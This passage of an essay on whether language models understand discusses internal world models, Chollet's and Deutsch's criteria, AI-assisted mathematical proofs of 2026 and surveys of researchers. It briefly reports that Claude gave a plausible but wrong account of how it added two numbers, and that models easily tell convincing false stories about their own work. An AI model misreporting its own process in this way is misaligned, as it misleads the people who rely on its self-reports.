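| Random routes, small model that also predicts its own next internal state | 99.9% | 94.8% | 78.5% |

The models with good maps usually coped with detours, while those with poor maps almost never did. Both performed similarly on the routes they had trained for, so the quality of a model's internal map was a better guide to its performance under new conditions than its ordinary score. Vafa and colleagues found the same pattern in Othello, where the model trained on random games played almost perfectly after forced detours and the one trained on championship games failed immediately. However, random training data may have produced both the good maps and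 the robust behaviour, since random routes and games contain many more unusual situations.

A network must also keep track of its position on the map. The large model trained on random routes has about as good a map as the small ones, but loses track of its position more often. Beckmann and colleagues suggest asking how well a network carries out each part of the job, such as representing the streets, keeping track of its position and choosing a direction, rather than whether it has a world model. They found that one of these abilities can fail while another still works. When they removed the part of the network that encodes the direction of the destination, the network still made legal turns but could no longer find distant places.

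How far a model generalises depends on which regularities it captures, as well as on whether its parts fit together. The clock network handles every pair of numbers on its clock and nothing else. A Keplerian network could predict the motion of a new planet on an elliptical orbit. An ellipse would not help it predict the path of a spacecraft that fires its engines, but Newton's law would.

If each rule in a patchwork works only for inputs like those that produced it, the patchwork will eventually meet a case that no rule covers. Claude's two paths are enough to add 36 and 59, but adding ten-digit numbers requires either many more paths or a way of reusing the same ones, column by column. Reusing paths is much more promising, because a system that can apply its rules in new combinations could handle a very wide range of tasks without any central theory. Chollet himself thinks that intelligence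 consists in recombining a fairly small number of elements.

People may work in much the same way. Freeborn suspects that most human understanding is unspoken and piecemeal, including our understanding of how to walk, play chess and learn to speak. A physicist can catch a ball without solving Newton's equations, but would probably miss it on the Moon. The physicist could work out why, though, and would soon adjust. Under Chollet's criterion, the adjustment would count in the physicist's favor whether it came from a theory or from a few more local rules, while under the internal-model criterion it would still matter what had changed inside.

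The theorem that general agents must contain world models limits how far Chollet's and Freeborn's criteria can diverge, at least in the simple environments it covers. The model could still be spread across many local rules. A broadly capable patchwork of such rules would therefore pass Chollet's test, and would probably also count as understanding to some degree on Freeborn's account, which requires the model to be adequate but not tidy.

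## Deutsch's criterion: creating explanations, and the evidence of AI discoveries

David Deutsch thinks that understanding requires explanations, so a system would not meet his criterion just by passing every one of Chollet's tests or containing a perfect map of Manhattan. AI systems had made hardly any discoveries on which to test this criterion until 2026, when they solved some of the best-known open problems in mathematics.

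### The oracle

In *The Theory of Everything*, the first chapter of *The Fabric of Reality*, Deutsch (1997) imagines that an alien scientist gives us an oracle that can predict the outcome of any possible experiment but never explains anything. If science were only a way to make predictions, we would no longer need science. But suppose we want to build a spaceship. The oracle could tell us that a design would explode on take-off, but not how to prevent the explosion, and it could not have given us the design in the first place. To improve the ship, we would have to understand how it was supposed to work. The oracle would therefore replace laboratories, but we would still need theories. Deutsch adds that the physical world is already such an oracle, because it gives us the result of any experiment we carry out but no explanation.

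Deutsch also denies that a good summary is a form of understanding. Someone who memorises a formula for the positions of the planets can calculate positions that no archive contains, but in his view they understand the planets no better than someone who has memorised the archive. General relativity is different because it describes what gravity is, a curvature of space and time, and its predictions follow from that. This view contradicts the argument from compression, which treats a shorter description of the data as a step towards understanding.

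The oracle is a less convincing analogy for a language model than for a calculator, because some experiments produce explanations. If we asked the oracle what a team of excellent physicists would write given fifty years and a large budget, a correct prediction would contain their theory. Deutsch could reply that the oracle would have to do the physicists' thinking to predict their book. But Sutskever and Yudkowsky make a similar claim about text, that predicting it well enough requires modelling whatever produced it. The oracle example therefore does not prove that text prediction excludes explanation, although it does show that most predictions don't require any.

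Deutsch (2016) later argued that even a prediction depends on a background explanation. He points out that anyone who tests a theory must be able to explain why a particular experiment tests it, and therefore which other factors could spoil the result.

### Explanations that are hard to vary

In his 2009 talk *A new way to explain explanation*, Deutsch defines an explanation as an assertion about something unseen that accounts for what we see. For example, nobody has seen the nuclear reactions inside stars, but they account for the dots of light in the night sky. By this definition myths are explanations too, so he needs a way to tell good explanations from bad ones.

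In *The Reach of Explanations*, the first chapter of *The Beginning of Infinity*, Deutsch (2011) discusses the Greek myth of the seasons. Hades, the god of the underworld, abducts Persephone, and a marriage contract and a magic seed then compel her to return to him every year. While she is away, her mother, Demeter, grieves and makes the world cold. The myth implies that winter comes everywhere at once, which can be tested and is false, because Australia is warm when Greece is cold. But a believer who learned about Australia could say that Demeter drives the warmth away from her and into the southern hemisphere. A believer could also replace the contract with a yearly act of revenge. Nothing about winter requires any of these details, so a believer can adjust them to fit any observation.

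The true explanation of the seasons is that the Earth spins on a tilted axis, so the northern hemisphere leans towards the sun and gets its rays more directly for half the year, and the southern hemisphere does for the other half. Each part of this explanation is needed. The moon could not take the sun's place, for example, because its position in the sky does not repeat once a year. If travellers had found that both hemispheres had winter at the same time, no small change would have saved the theory. Deutsch calls such explanations hard to vary, and he thinks the search for them, more than testing, made modern science different from earlier thought. We reject most false theories without testing them. Nobody has checked whether eating a kilogram of grass cures a cold, because the idea includes no account of how the cure would work.

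In the 2009 talk he applied this to statistics, saying that when someone predicts a trend will continue without giving a hard-to-vary account of its cause, "you're being told a wizard did it". People who think LLMs contain only statistics about words would make the same objection to every token an LLM produces.

### Conjecture, criticism and universal explainers

Like the philosopher Karl Popper, Deutsch thinks people arrive at explanations by guessing. They notice a problem, which for Deutsch is a conflict between ideas. They alter and combine ideas they already have until they reach a guess that might resolve the conflict, then criticise it and, if it survives, test it. Observations help them choose between guesses but cannot supply the guesses.

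If Deutsch is right, nobody can extract a theory from data, and extracting patterns from data is a fair description of pretraining. In one of his examples, he had seen thousands of calendars by the end of 1999, and the year on every one began with 19. He still expected the next year to begin with 20, because he knew how calendars work. A system that only continued the pattern in the dates would have wrongly predicted another year beginning with 19. An LLM, however, would also have read what people wrote about the coming change, and could have got the answer from their explanation. This is why Deutsch puts so much weight on *creating* explanations, since repeating one that is already in the training data proves little.

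Deutsch does not think that creating explanations requires a brain. In a 2012 essay, of which the Oxford Martin School (2012) published a shortened version, he argued that a computer with enough time and memory can emulate anything that physical objects do, including brains. He concluded that AGI must be possible, and that Searle is wrong to dismiss the idea that the mind is a program as we might dismiss older comparisons with steam engines. Yet he wrote that the field had made "no progress whatever" towards AGI in six decades, because researchers did not know how people create explanations. He thinks this ability is what makes something a person, whether human or artificial.

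In *David Deutsch*, Patel's interview for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Deutsch defended the view that people are universal explainers, meaning that with enough memory and time they could understand anything that any other being can. Patel objected that more than a fifth of American adults cannot do basic tasks such as adding up a bank deposit slip, and asked whether they could have created the theory of quantum computing. Deutsch answered that they could, unless they had brain damage, and that their culture and interests, not their hardware, hold them back. Patel was not persuaded and cited twin studies that suggest a large genetic influence on intelligence.

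Most people never contribute a new explanation to science, but Deutsch still counts them as able to create explanations, partly because they had to guess what other people meant in order to learn their first language. By the same reasoning, an LLM's lack of discoveries cannot prove that it lacks this ability.

### Why scores and internal models would not satisfy him

Patel also described a cat that opens a door by climbing onto a worktop and jumping on the handle, although it has never seen another animal do this. He suggested that the cat had formed a theory and tested it. Deutsch disagreed, and gave the example of a wolf chasing a rabbit through a pattern of trees that no wolf has ever encountered. He said the wolf can find its way around each tree because its genes contain an extremely sophisticated program for dealing with such places, and that another wolf in the same situation would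 do the same thing. He thinks this requires no creativity, whereas telling a scary story about a wolf does.

The wolf copes with unforeseen situations, so it might do quite well by Chollet's criterion, but it would fail Deutsch's. For Deutsch, a model that mastered ARC-AGI could fail his criterion too.

He is also suspicious of tests as such. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, Deutsch (2019) argues that programs with a fixed goal improve by considering fewer possibilities. Chess programs improved as programmers narrowed their search to moves likely to win. A person can instead play for an amusing position, lose on purpose or invent a new game. He concludes that nobody can create a thinking program by choosing a testable objective and training the program to meet it. According to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *Knowledge Creation and AI*, he said in a talk that progress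 in AI is not progress in AGI.

The argument fits chess programs much better than LLMs. Pretraining gave LLMs a far wider range of possible outputs than earlier programs, and anyone can ask one to invent a new game. The argument applies more strongly to the reinforcement learning stage, where a grader rewards answers that meet a fixed standard, but systems trained this way made the discoveries of 2026.

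An internal model would not be enough for Deutsch either. A network that predicts orbits could compute the right force at every step and still resemble the person who memorised a formula. But this position is hard to reconcile with his own definition, in which an explanation accounts for the seen in terms of the unseen. Othello-GPT's internal board seems to fit that definition, because the board never appears in the tokens the network reads and it accounts for which moves are legal. Deutsch could answer that the network never proposed the board as a solution to a problem and cannot ask whether it is wrong. Training produced the board through many small adjustments, as evolution produced the wolf's program. This distinction is reasonable, but it concerns how the internal model arose and what the system can do with it, not whether the model explains anything.

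### The exchange with Sam Altman

On 24 September 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was in Berlin to collect an award from the publisher Axel Springer. Telecomlive's *'Would that be enough to convince you'* reports that his host, Mathias Döpfner, asked Altman about his favourite book, *The Beginning of Infinity*, then surprised him by bringing in Deutsch by live link from Oxford.

Altman asked Deutsch to imagine that in a few years GPT-8, a future OpenAI model, solved quantum gravity, the problem of reconciling general relativity with quantum theory. The model could also describe how it had done so, which problems it had been thinking about and why it had chosen this one, but its answers would still look like the output of a language model. Altman asked whether that would be enough, and Deutsch agreed that it would, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says GPT-8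 will be true AGI if it*. One objection in the article is that a model could solve quantum gravity and still be poor at many other things. Deutsch would probably not accept this, because he thinks that anything that can create explanations at all can in principle create them about everything.

The story is essential to the test because the oracle could have produced correct equations without any account of the problem they solve. But LLMs can very easily produce a convincing story, even a false one. Claude, for example, gave a plausible but wrong account of how it had added 36 and 59. A record a model kept while working would be much better evidence than a story it told afterwards.

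### Understanding or personhood

Deutsch has since put even more weight on the choice of problem. In a statement quoted by The Decoder, he says that we know people are general intelligences "by telling their story", and that human thinking is primarily about "choosing motivations" rather than translating them into actions. The 2019 essay already describes objectives as ideas like any others, which a thinker creates and improves along the way, so he did not invent this condition to exclude LLMs.

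Choosing one's own motivations is an odd condition for understanding, though. A student who masters general relativity understands it even if the course was compulsory. Deutsch would agree, because he thinks that learners must guess at explanations and correct their guesses even when a teacher already knows the answer. That part of his theory is about understanding, while choosing one's own motivations has more to do with being a person, a status that carries rights in his 2012 essay. He wrote there that taking away the computer on which an AGI was running would be murder, or at least something like imprisonment.

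Deutsch believes that creating explanations and choosing one's own goals go together, since only people create explanations. If an AI system found a new explanation for a problem someone had given it, he would have to call the system a person, deny that it had found an explanation, or accept that a system can create explanations without choosing its own goals.

A weaker version of the condition does seem relevant to understanding. To solve a hard problem, one has to notice smaller problems along the way, such as why a promising idea failed, and decide which to pursue. A system can do this even if someone else chose the main problem.

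### Einstein's lift

Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argued at the start of 2026 that LLMs cannot form new explanatory hypotheses. *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of inference. Deduction applies a rule to a case, induction finds a rule that fits many cases, and abduction comes up with a cause or a new rule to explain something surprising. Zahavy accepts that LLMs have mastered induction and are rapidly getting better at deduction, but says they are "structurally incapable" of the abductive leaps that scientific invention requires.

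His main example is general relativity. When Einstein began work on it in 1907, physicists had almost no evidence that Newton's theory of gravity needed replacing, so a system that learned by reducing its errors would have had hardly any to reduce. Measurements had confirmed to about one part in a billion that objects fall at the same rate whatever they are made of. The only known anomaly was a small drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers blamed on an undiscovered planet they called Vulcan.

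Einstein instead imagined a physicist in a closed lift that accelerates through empty space. If the physicist lets go of some objects, the floor accelerates toward them, so they all seem to fall at the same rate, as they would under gravity. Einstein guessed that acceleration and gravity were locally the same thing. Zahavy thinks that a modern LLM given Einstein's physical assumptions could plausibly derive the rest of the theory, including Mercury's orbit. He argues that it could not have found the assumptions themselves, because it has no experience of falling. He proposes giving AI systems realistic simulated worlds in which they can act and see what happens.

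Deutsch would accept the historical half of this argument, since it supports his view that theories do not come from data. He would reject the half about bodies, because he thinks that the senses never supply theories and that a computer can do whatever the relevant parts of a brain do. Zahavy's evidence that physical sensation mattered is mostly Einstein's own recollection, and people can be wrong about where their ideas came from.

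Zahavy also says that ARC puzzles require an abductive leap because they give too few examples for induction. The best models now solve nearly all of the puzzles in the first two versions, so by his own description they can make some abductive leaps. He could still argue that the puzzles don't involve imagining a physical situation, as Einstein did, but that claim would concern only one source of hypotheses and be much narrower than his title.

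### Claude's Cycles

About a month later Donald Knuth, a Stanford computer scientist famous for *The Art of Computer Programming*, learned that Claude Opus 4.6 had solved a problem he had been working on for several weeks. *Claude's Cycles* (Knuth, 2026) describes what happened in unusual detail.

The problem is set in an imaginary building with m × m × m rooms. Each room has coordinates i, j and k, which run from 0 to m − 1. Every room has three one-way exits, and each exit increases a different coordinate by 1, or returns it to 0 if it is already m − 1. The task is to find three round trips that each visit every room exactly once and never share an exit. With m = 3, there are 27 rooms and 81 exits, and the three trips together use all 81 exits.

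Knuth had solved this for m = 3 and wanted a general method. His friend Filip Stappers had found solutions for every size from 4 to 16, but no general pattern. Stappers gave Claude the problem in Knuth's words and told it to write up each attempt before it started the next. Claude made 31 attempts in about an hour:

- It tried simple formulas and then a brute-force search, which was too slow.
- At attempt 15 it sorted the rooms into layers according to the remainder when i + j + k is divided by m. Every exit leads from one layer to the next.
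- A partly random search then found solutions for particular sizes. After attempt 25 Claude noted that this method "cannot give a general construction. Need pure math."
- Attempt 27 almost worked, and attempt 29 showed that many similar ideas could not.
- At attempt 30 it went back to a solution from the random search and noticed that the choice of exit in each layer depended on only one coordinate. Attempt 31 turned this into a short program.

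Stappers ran the program for every odd m from 3 to 101, and it worked each time. Those 50 successful runs did not prove that the method always works, or explain why it does. Knuth supplied the proof, and we can follow part of it for one of the trips. This trip visits all the rooms with one value of i before moving to the next. While i is 0, k goes up by 2 each time the trip returns to layer 0, continuing from 0 after m − 1. Going up in twos eventually reaches every value of k if m is odd, but only half of them if m is even. The proof therefore gives a reason why this construction needs an odd m.

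Knuth then asked how many solutions of this type there are, a question nobody had given to Claude. He found that exactly 760 work for all odd sizes, and proved what they have in common. In Deutsch's terms, many details of Claude's solution were easy to vary, and Knuth's theorem explained which changes were allowed.

So Knuth chose the problem, Claude found the construction, and Knuth explained it. But Claude's notes look a good deal like conjecture and criticism. Claude gave up a method that was producing correct answers because they did not lead to a general rule, although finding one was part of the problem it was given. It also chose many of the smaller problems it worked on.

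The work was less orderly than it appears from the notes. Stappers had to restart Claude several times and keep reminding it to record its progress. For even sizes, it found solutions for m = 4, 6 and 8 but no general rule. When Stappers asked it to continue, it eventually could no longer write and run its test programs properly. The even case was still open when Knuth revised his note on 2 March.

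### Counterexamples and borrowed techniques

By the summer, AI systems had settled much better-known questions. Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026) divides these results into two groups. The first group consists of counterexamples to statements that people had been trying to prove, such as the Jacobian conjecture in algebra. The counterexamples were hard to find but quick to check. In the second group, the AI applied a known technique where nobody had thought to use it.

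The essay's example of a borrowed technique is the unit distance problem, which asks how many pairs among a given number of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. For 80 years, most mathematicians believed that a known arrangement was essentially the best possible. An OpenAI model disproved this with ideas from algebraic number theory. The essay suggests that an expert in that field would probably have succeeded too, but had no particular reason to try. Its writers had not yet seen an AI develop a substantial new conceptual framework to solve a problem. They called current systems strong at recombining ideas and weak at building new theory, though they expected this to change fairly soon.

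Deutsch says that people create theories by rearranging and altering existing ideas, so from his point of view recombination is not a decisive objection. He cares whether the result solves a problem and is hard to vary. The unit distance result unexpectedly connected two subjects, and a person who had made that connection would have received a lot of credit for creativity.

The autumn results answered the first half of the essay's complaint. djbinder's *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, published on LessWrong in December 2026, ranks open problems by how often mathematical papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were solved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results, compared with fewer than 32 in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. Among the top 300, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the results people had achieved over the previous decade. AI therefore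 does not mainly find counterexamples. The count does not show how many of the other results relied on borrowed techniques. Establishing that requires examining individual proofs.

### The Unique Games proof

On 6 October OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which the computer scientist Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. The conjecture is about lists of conditions that each link two unknowns, so that the value of one fixes the value of the other. If some choice of values meets every condition, such a choice is easy to find. But Khot conjectured that it is NP-hard to distinguish a list where some choice meets nearly all the conditions from a list where every choice fails nearly all of them. This means that no fast method exists unless P = NP, which few experts believe.

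The proof has consequences for many practical problems. Suppose we want to divide the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. A fast method from the 1990s always achieves at least about 87.8 per cent of the largest possible number of such links. We now know that a fast method with any better guarantee would imply P = NP.

Scott Aaronson's post *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof contains a completely new construction. Khot had posed the problem, but the AI supplied the central idea, which experts did not recognise from elsewhere. This goes well beyond the summer's results, which used borrowed techniques. One construction is less than a new theory, so it only partly answers the complaint that AI does not build new conceptual frameworks.

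The proof also comes close to an explanation in Deutsch's sense. A proof that a problem is NP-hard gives a way to turn any example of a problem already known to be hard into an example of the new one, so anyone who could solve the new problem quickly could also solve the old one quickly. This construction explains why the new problem is hard. OpenAI also released a version of the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, but checking a construction is a different task from coming up with it.

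### The Riemann hypothesis and what a proof explains

The most famous result of the year was more of a joint effort. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed that the zeros of the zeta function follow a simple pattern, which has important consequences for how the prime numbers are distributed. Anthropic published an attempt at a proof by Claude in the summer. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the company, released a proof that Alpöge and Claude had found together. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026) quotes Alpöge, who describes guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". It is unclear from this description which of them had the decisive idea.

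The proof consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, and the Lean community certified it the next day. The hypothesis is therefore true, but such a certificate does not necessarily help anyone understand why. Reading the proof nonstop at one line a second would take more than six months. A version with 76,000 lines appeared on 25 November and would take about 21 hours at the same speed. Deutsch says that superfluous detail is a common defect of bad explanations and that removing it sometimes leaves a good one. More than 99 per cent of the original lines were unnecessary, but the shorter version is still hard to read.

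The logician Jeremy Avigad had discussed the difference between proving and understanding a few months earlier. Avigad (2026), in *Mathematical Understanding*, gives two proofs of the same fact: if two numbers are each the sum of two squares, so is their product. For example, 5 is 2² + 1² and 13 is 3² + 2², and their product, 65, is 7² + 4². Anyone who remembers school algebra can confirm the general rule by multiplying out both sides:

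$$(a^2+b^2)(c^2+d^2) = (ac-bd)^2 + (ad+bc)^2$$

This proves the fact but doesn't show why it is true. The other proof uses numbers of the form a + bi, where i is a square root of −1. Each such number has a "norm", which is a² + b², so every sum of two squares is the norm of some number. When we multiply two of these numbers, their norms multiply too. The product of two sums of two squares is therefore also a norm, and so a sum of two squares. Readers can see how someone might have thought of this proof, and where else the idea might work.

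Avigad argues that understanding mathematics consists in having abilities of this sort. Someone who understands a proof can justify each step, and could also have found the proof or others like it. He thinks a theory of mathematical understanding can ignore whether the abilities belong to a student, a neural network or a whole community of mathematicians. This view is closer to Chollet's than to Deutsch's, and it implies that a system that helped to write a proof may understand it better than the people who receive it. Claude's part in discovering the Riemann proof is good evidence that Claude has some of the relevant abilities, while a mathematician who has only seen the certificate has gained knowledge but may have gained none of those abilities.

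Avigad also describes how many mathematicians were unhappy after Appel and Haken used a computer in 1976 to prove that four colours are enough for any map. William Thurston thought these mathematicians had little doubt about the result but wanted to understand it. Their complaint is about what a proof does for people, so it does not show that whatever produced the proof lacked understanding.

### What is left of the doubts

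Zahavy conceded in advance that AI would get better at proving theorems, and he restricted his proposal to the physical sciences. But he also wrote that mathematics needs an abductive leap. Logical steps can confirm that a new construction works only after it has been thought of, and an AI thought of the one in the Unique Games proof. It is no longer plausible that LLM-based systems are structurally incapable of such leaps in general. These results don't affect his argument about physics, because none of them is a new physical principle. Quantum gravity would be a good test of that argument, because there is very little data for a system to learn from.

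No system has met the last part of Altman's test either. In each of these cases people had posed the problem, sometimes more than a century earlier. djbinder's ranking could not have included an exception, because it lists only problems that mathematicians already write about. The systems therefore have not qualified as people by Deutsch's account. But it is hard to deny that the Unique Games construction gives a reason why something is true, and few people would call the system that found it a person. The simplest conclusion is that a system can create an explanation for a problem it did not choose, and that Deutsch was wrong to tie creating explanations so closely to choosing problems.

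Avigad's history of the zeta function contains a good example of a kind of creativity between solving a known problem and choosing a purpose in life. Riemann's work on the function made it possible for Hadamard and de la Vallée Poussin to prove the prime number theorem 37 years later, in 1896. Much of his achievement was seeing that the function was worth defining and studying the way he did. Mathematicians could recognise how valuable this was only by using it, and they may likewise need years to find out how much else they can do with the construction in the Unique Games proof.

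## Surveys and definitions: how far the dispute is about a word

Avigad and Deutsch could agree on every fact about how an AI system found a proof and still disagree about whether it understands the proof, because they mean different things by "understand". If the wider dispute is like this, more evidence will not end it. Surveys show that researchers are divided fairly evenly, but the surveys did not define the word, so the answers mix opinions about models with opinions about what the word means.

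### The 2022 survey of language researchers

In *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) asked researchers in natural language processing (NLP) whether they agreed with about 30 controversial statements. One was that "some generative model trained only on text" could, with enough data and computing power, "understand natural language in some non-trivial sense". Of those who took a side, 51 per cent agreed at least weakly.

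In all, 480 people completed the survey. The published results cover the 327 who had recently written at least two papers for the field's main venues, about 5 per cent of everyone who had done so. Americans made up 58 per cent of these 327, compared with 35 per cent of the members of the field's main association. In the United States, 61 per cent of respondents agreed with the statement, compared with only 31 per cent in Europe, so a more representative sample might well have produced a majority against it.

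The statement was about what some model could do in principle, so a researcher who thought GPT-3 understood nothing could still agree with it. Anyone who disagreed had to think, as Bender and Koller do, that no amount of text would be enough. When the statement also allowed the model to learn from images or sensors, 67 per cent agreed. Only 36 per cent thought text-only tests could measure how well a model understands language, so some respondents must believe that a model could learn to understand from text but that no written test could show it.

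Respondents also guessed what share of their colleagues would agree with each statement. Their average guess for the statement about text-only models, 49 per cent, was almost exactly right. Their biggest error was about scale. On average they expected 47 per cent to agree that larger versions of existing techniques could solve practically any important problem in NLP, but only 17 per cent did.

Michael and colleagues deliberately left "understand" undefined and told respondents to answer according to how they thought the community should use the word. Two people with the same expectations of language models could therefore have given opposite answers. Many respondents complained that the lack of a definition made the questions harder, though no more than 5 per cent called any one question ill-posed.

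Mitchell and Krakauer cite the result as evidence of "stark divisions". (They give the number of respondents as 480, but the 51 per cent refers to the smaller group.) They think the main question is whether LLMs form concepts as people do, meaning mental models of causes and effects. If LLMs don't, the next question is whether an enormous system of statistical correlations could serve the same purpose. If it could, they suggest, we might call it a new, nonhuman form of understanding. Researchers can investigate whether LLMs form such concepts by looking inside them, but they can't determine by experiment whether a successful system of correlations should be called understanding.

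*Understanding Understanding* (2024) notes that Mitchell and Krakauer offer no definition of their own. In an interview republished by the Lifeboat Foundation as *Does GPT-4 Really Understand What We're Saying?*, Krakauer answered "yes and no", and added that when researchers say that models do or don't understand us, "it's not clear that we're agreeing on our concept of understanding".

### Later surveys of researchers and the public

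Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues (2025) surveyed 303 researchers in fields from NLP to neuroscience between November 2024 and January 2025 for *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models*. When asked which criteria of intelligence current systems such as ChatGPT lacked, 36 per cent ticked "language understanding (in your definition of this term)". Højer and colleagues see this as a change from the even split of 2022.

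The comparison is unreliable, because the earlier survey was about a possible model trained only on text and this one was about existing products. An unticked box is also weak evidence of a belief. In the same list, 47 per cent did not tick embodiment, defined as being situated in a physical environment, although ChatGPT has no body.

Respondents were much less willing to call current LLM-based systems intelligent. Only 29 per cent did so, and more respondents called ants intelligent than chatbots. Generalisation was the criterion most often considered relevant to intelligence, chosen by 86 per cent, and 54 per cent said that current systems lacked it. Most of these researchers therefore share Chollet's view of what matters, at least for intelligence. They answered before models had mastered ARC-AGI-3 or solved famous open problems, so the figures are a poor guide to opinion now. But in October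 2026, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still described the field as "deeply divided" over whether models understand what they read and write.

In August 2025, the Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research asked 2,301 American adults how AI works, without using the word "understand". Mishra (2026) analysed the data in *How do people think AI works?*. Asked what an AI system does when it answers a question, 45 per cent said it was "looking up the exact answer in a database", 21 per cent that it followed a script of prewritten responses, and 6 per cent that a person wrote each answer. Only 28 per cent chose the answer Mishra counts as correct, that it uses learned patterns to guess the next words. Regular users of AI were no more likely to choose that answer.

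Almost half the public, then, believes that language models work something like Block's look-up machine, a view few researchers on either side of this dispute would defend. Ngo could have chosen the "correct" answer too, since he objected to the words "without any understanding".

People's views of what models can do also depend on how the models are presented to them. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), some participants watched short videos about LLMs before rating the models' mental capacities, such as understanding how others feel. Presenting the models as companions changed the ratings. According to *NLP Meets the World* (2025), researchers and the public use words like "understand" differently. Most people would find it reasonable to say that a human must understand something to predict it, but researchers do not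 agree that this holds for a language model.

### Five positions on meaning

One way to make progress is to replace the single question with several about particular abilities. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, distinguishes two such abilities. Inferential semantics is a grasp of how pieces of text relate to each other, for example that buying a car implies buying a vehicle. Referential semantics connects words to the things they are about. Søgaard finds five positions in the literature and defends a sixth, shown in the last row of the table.

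| Position | Relations between pieces of text | Relations between words and things |
|---|---|---|
| All syntax | No | No |
| Inference only | Yes | No |
| Internal map | Yes | Yes, because the model's internal structure resembles the world's |
| Shared history | Yes | Yes, because training connects the model to people who use the words |
| Chatbots only | Yes | Only if the model has also learned from people's feedback |
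| Søgaard's own | Yes | Yes, through both structure and history |

Searle holds the position in the top row, as do Bender and Koller. Søgaard replies that a system with no grasp of inference must have memorised every inference it makes, and that LLMs are too small to memorise most of their training data. He suspects that people in this camp accept that LLMs grasp inference but call it syntax. If so, their disagreement with the "inference only" camp is largely about what counts as syntax.

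Whether models connect words to things is a more substantial question. *Agentic Large Language Models* repeats the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad's comparison of a system whose symbols are defined only by other symbols to someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Søgaard's evidence suggests a partial solution. The points that represent "dog", "cat" and "horse" in an English model lie in much the same arrangement as the points for "Hund", "Katze" and "Pferd" in a German one. Researchers have used such similarities to align the two sets of points and extract a bilingual dictionary without learning from any translations. Others have matched the representations in language models with those in image models.

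Søgaard calls this weak reference because it links one representation to another, not to an actual dog. But the two camps can test whether the link exists. If the arrangements had turned out unrelated, the "internal map" position would be hard to defend.

Søgaard objects to the "chatbots only" position with a thought experiment. Suppose that a pretrained model already converses so well that training on human feedback changes none of its parameters. On the "chatbots only" position, the copy that went through this training would connect words to things and the original would not, although the two are identical. If people downloaded thousands of copies of each, only some of the copies would understand language. Søgaard finds this absurd, but it is not obviously so, because some properties depend on history. A perfectly forged banknote, for example, is still a forgery. But testing the two models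 could not settle the matter, because they would answer every question identically.

Another of his examples shows that history alone is not enough either. Two models train on the same text and both learn to complete "Benny slams the" with "door", but the first has associated "door" with slamming and the second with Benny. They have the same connection to the people who wrote the text, yet most of us would say that the first understands the sentence better. They would also behave differently, since the second might complete "Benny eats the" with "door".

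### What counts as understanding in *Machine understanding*

The review *Machine understanding*, by Chen, Grimm, Russakovsky and Lombrozo, covers understanding of any kind, not only of language. Chen and colleagues treat understanding as a relation between a system and a target, and ask that any claim about it specify both. "LLMs" could mean a type of network, one trained model, or a model with access to the web. People who argued over whether Astra or its harness deserved credit for Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score were partly disagreeing about which system they were discussing.

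They then sort accounts of understanding into two families. Model-based accounts define understanding as having the right internal representations or procedures, while ability-based accounts define it as performing well. The internal-model criterion therefore belongs to the first family and Chollet's criterion mostly to the second. Either kind of account can also require the right history, such as contact with the thing understood, or the right experience, as when a mother tells her 13-year-old daughter that she doesn't yet know what love is.

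An example in the review shows how the families come apart. Two programs predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP stores real measurements and gets 83 per cent of a test right. EQUATION calculates

$$d = \tfrac{1}{2}gt^2$$

where g is the acceleration due to gravity and t is the time. It ignores air resistance and scores only 76 per cent. Someone who thinks that test performance constitutes understanding will say that LOOK-UP understands falling objects better. Someone who treats performance only as evidence of what is inside will prefer EQUATION, because it represents how distance depends on time. If LOOK-UP has entries for whole seconds only, it has no answer for 2.5 seconds, whereas EQUATION gives about 31 metres. An ability-based account can therefore also favour EQUATION, provided that it counts performance on new cases.

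Chen and colleagues think the most useful account of understanding depends on why someone is asking. People who use AI as a tool mainly need it to perform well, which favours an ability-based account. Scientists who study a chess program to learn about chess care more about what is inside it. For an AI therapist or companion, history and experience may matter too. Suppose an AI therapist has learned about a patient called Alex, and conversations with another, very similar Alex would have left it in exactly the same state. We might still hesitate to say it understands the second Alex, whom it has never met.

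This pluralism is sensible, but it makes claims of understanding hard to prove wrong. A company could advertise that its product understands patients and, when the product failed, say it meant some other kind of understanding. Specifying the account of understanding before looking at the results would prevent this.

### Banning the word

In *Verbal Disputes*, Chalmers describes a way to find out how much of a disagreement is about language. He borrows an example from William James, in which a man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the tree stays between them. The man goes round the squirrel if "going round" means passing to the north, east, south and west of it, but not if it means passing in front of it, then to one side, then behind it. Everyone agrees about where the man and the squirrel are, so once they separate the two meanings they have nothing left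 to argue about.

Chalmers calls a dispute verbal if it arises wholly because the parties disagree about what some expression means. They can check by trying to state their disagreement without that expression. Two people who agree on what "planet" means will probably agree on whether Pluto is one, but two people who agree on what "killed" means may still disagree about whether Oswald killed Kennedy.

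The disagreement over LOOK-UP and EQUATION does not survive this test, because both sides know the scores and how the programs work. Neither does the disagreement over the two identical chatbots, unless someone thinks their histories will make some further difference. The three views from the start of the debate survive in part. The table restates them without "understand" or any obvious synonym. Since Ngo gave no definition, the first row is a reconstruction.

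| | Claim without the word | What would count against it | What remains a choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ngo | LLMs represent many of the things that text describes, and use these representations to produce their answers | Changing the representations makes no appropriate difference to the answers | Whether this is enough, or a system must also cope with new tasks |
| Chollet | LLMs that answer directly, without search, fail even simple tasks if neither they nor their developers have prepared for that kind of task | Such models do well at a wide range of these tasks on first meeting them | Whether breadth matters more than reliable performance on familiar tasks |
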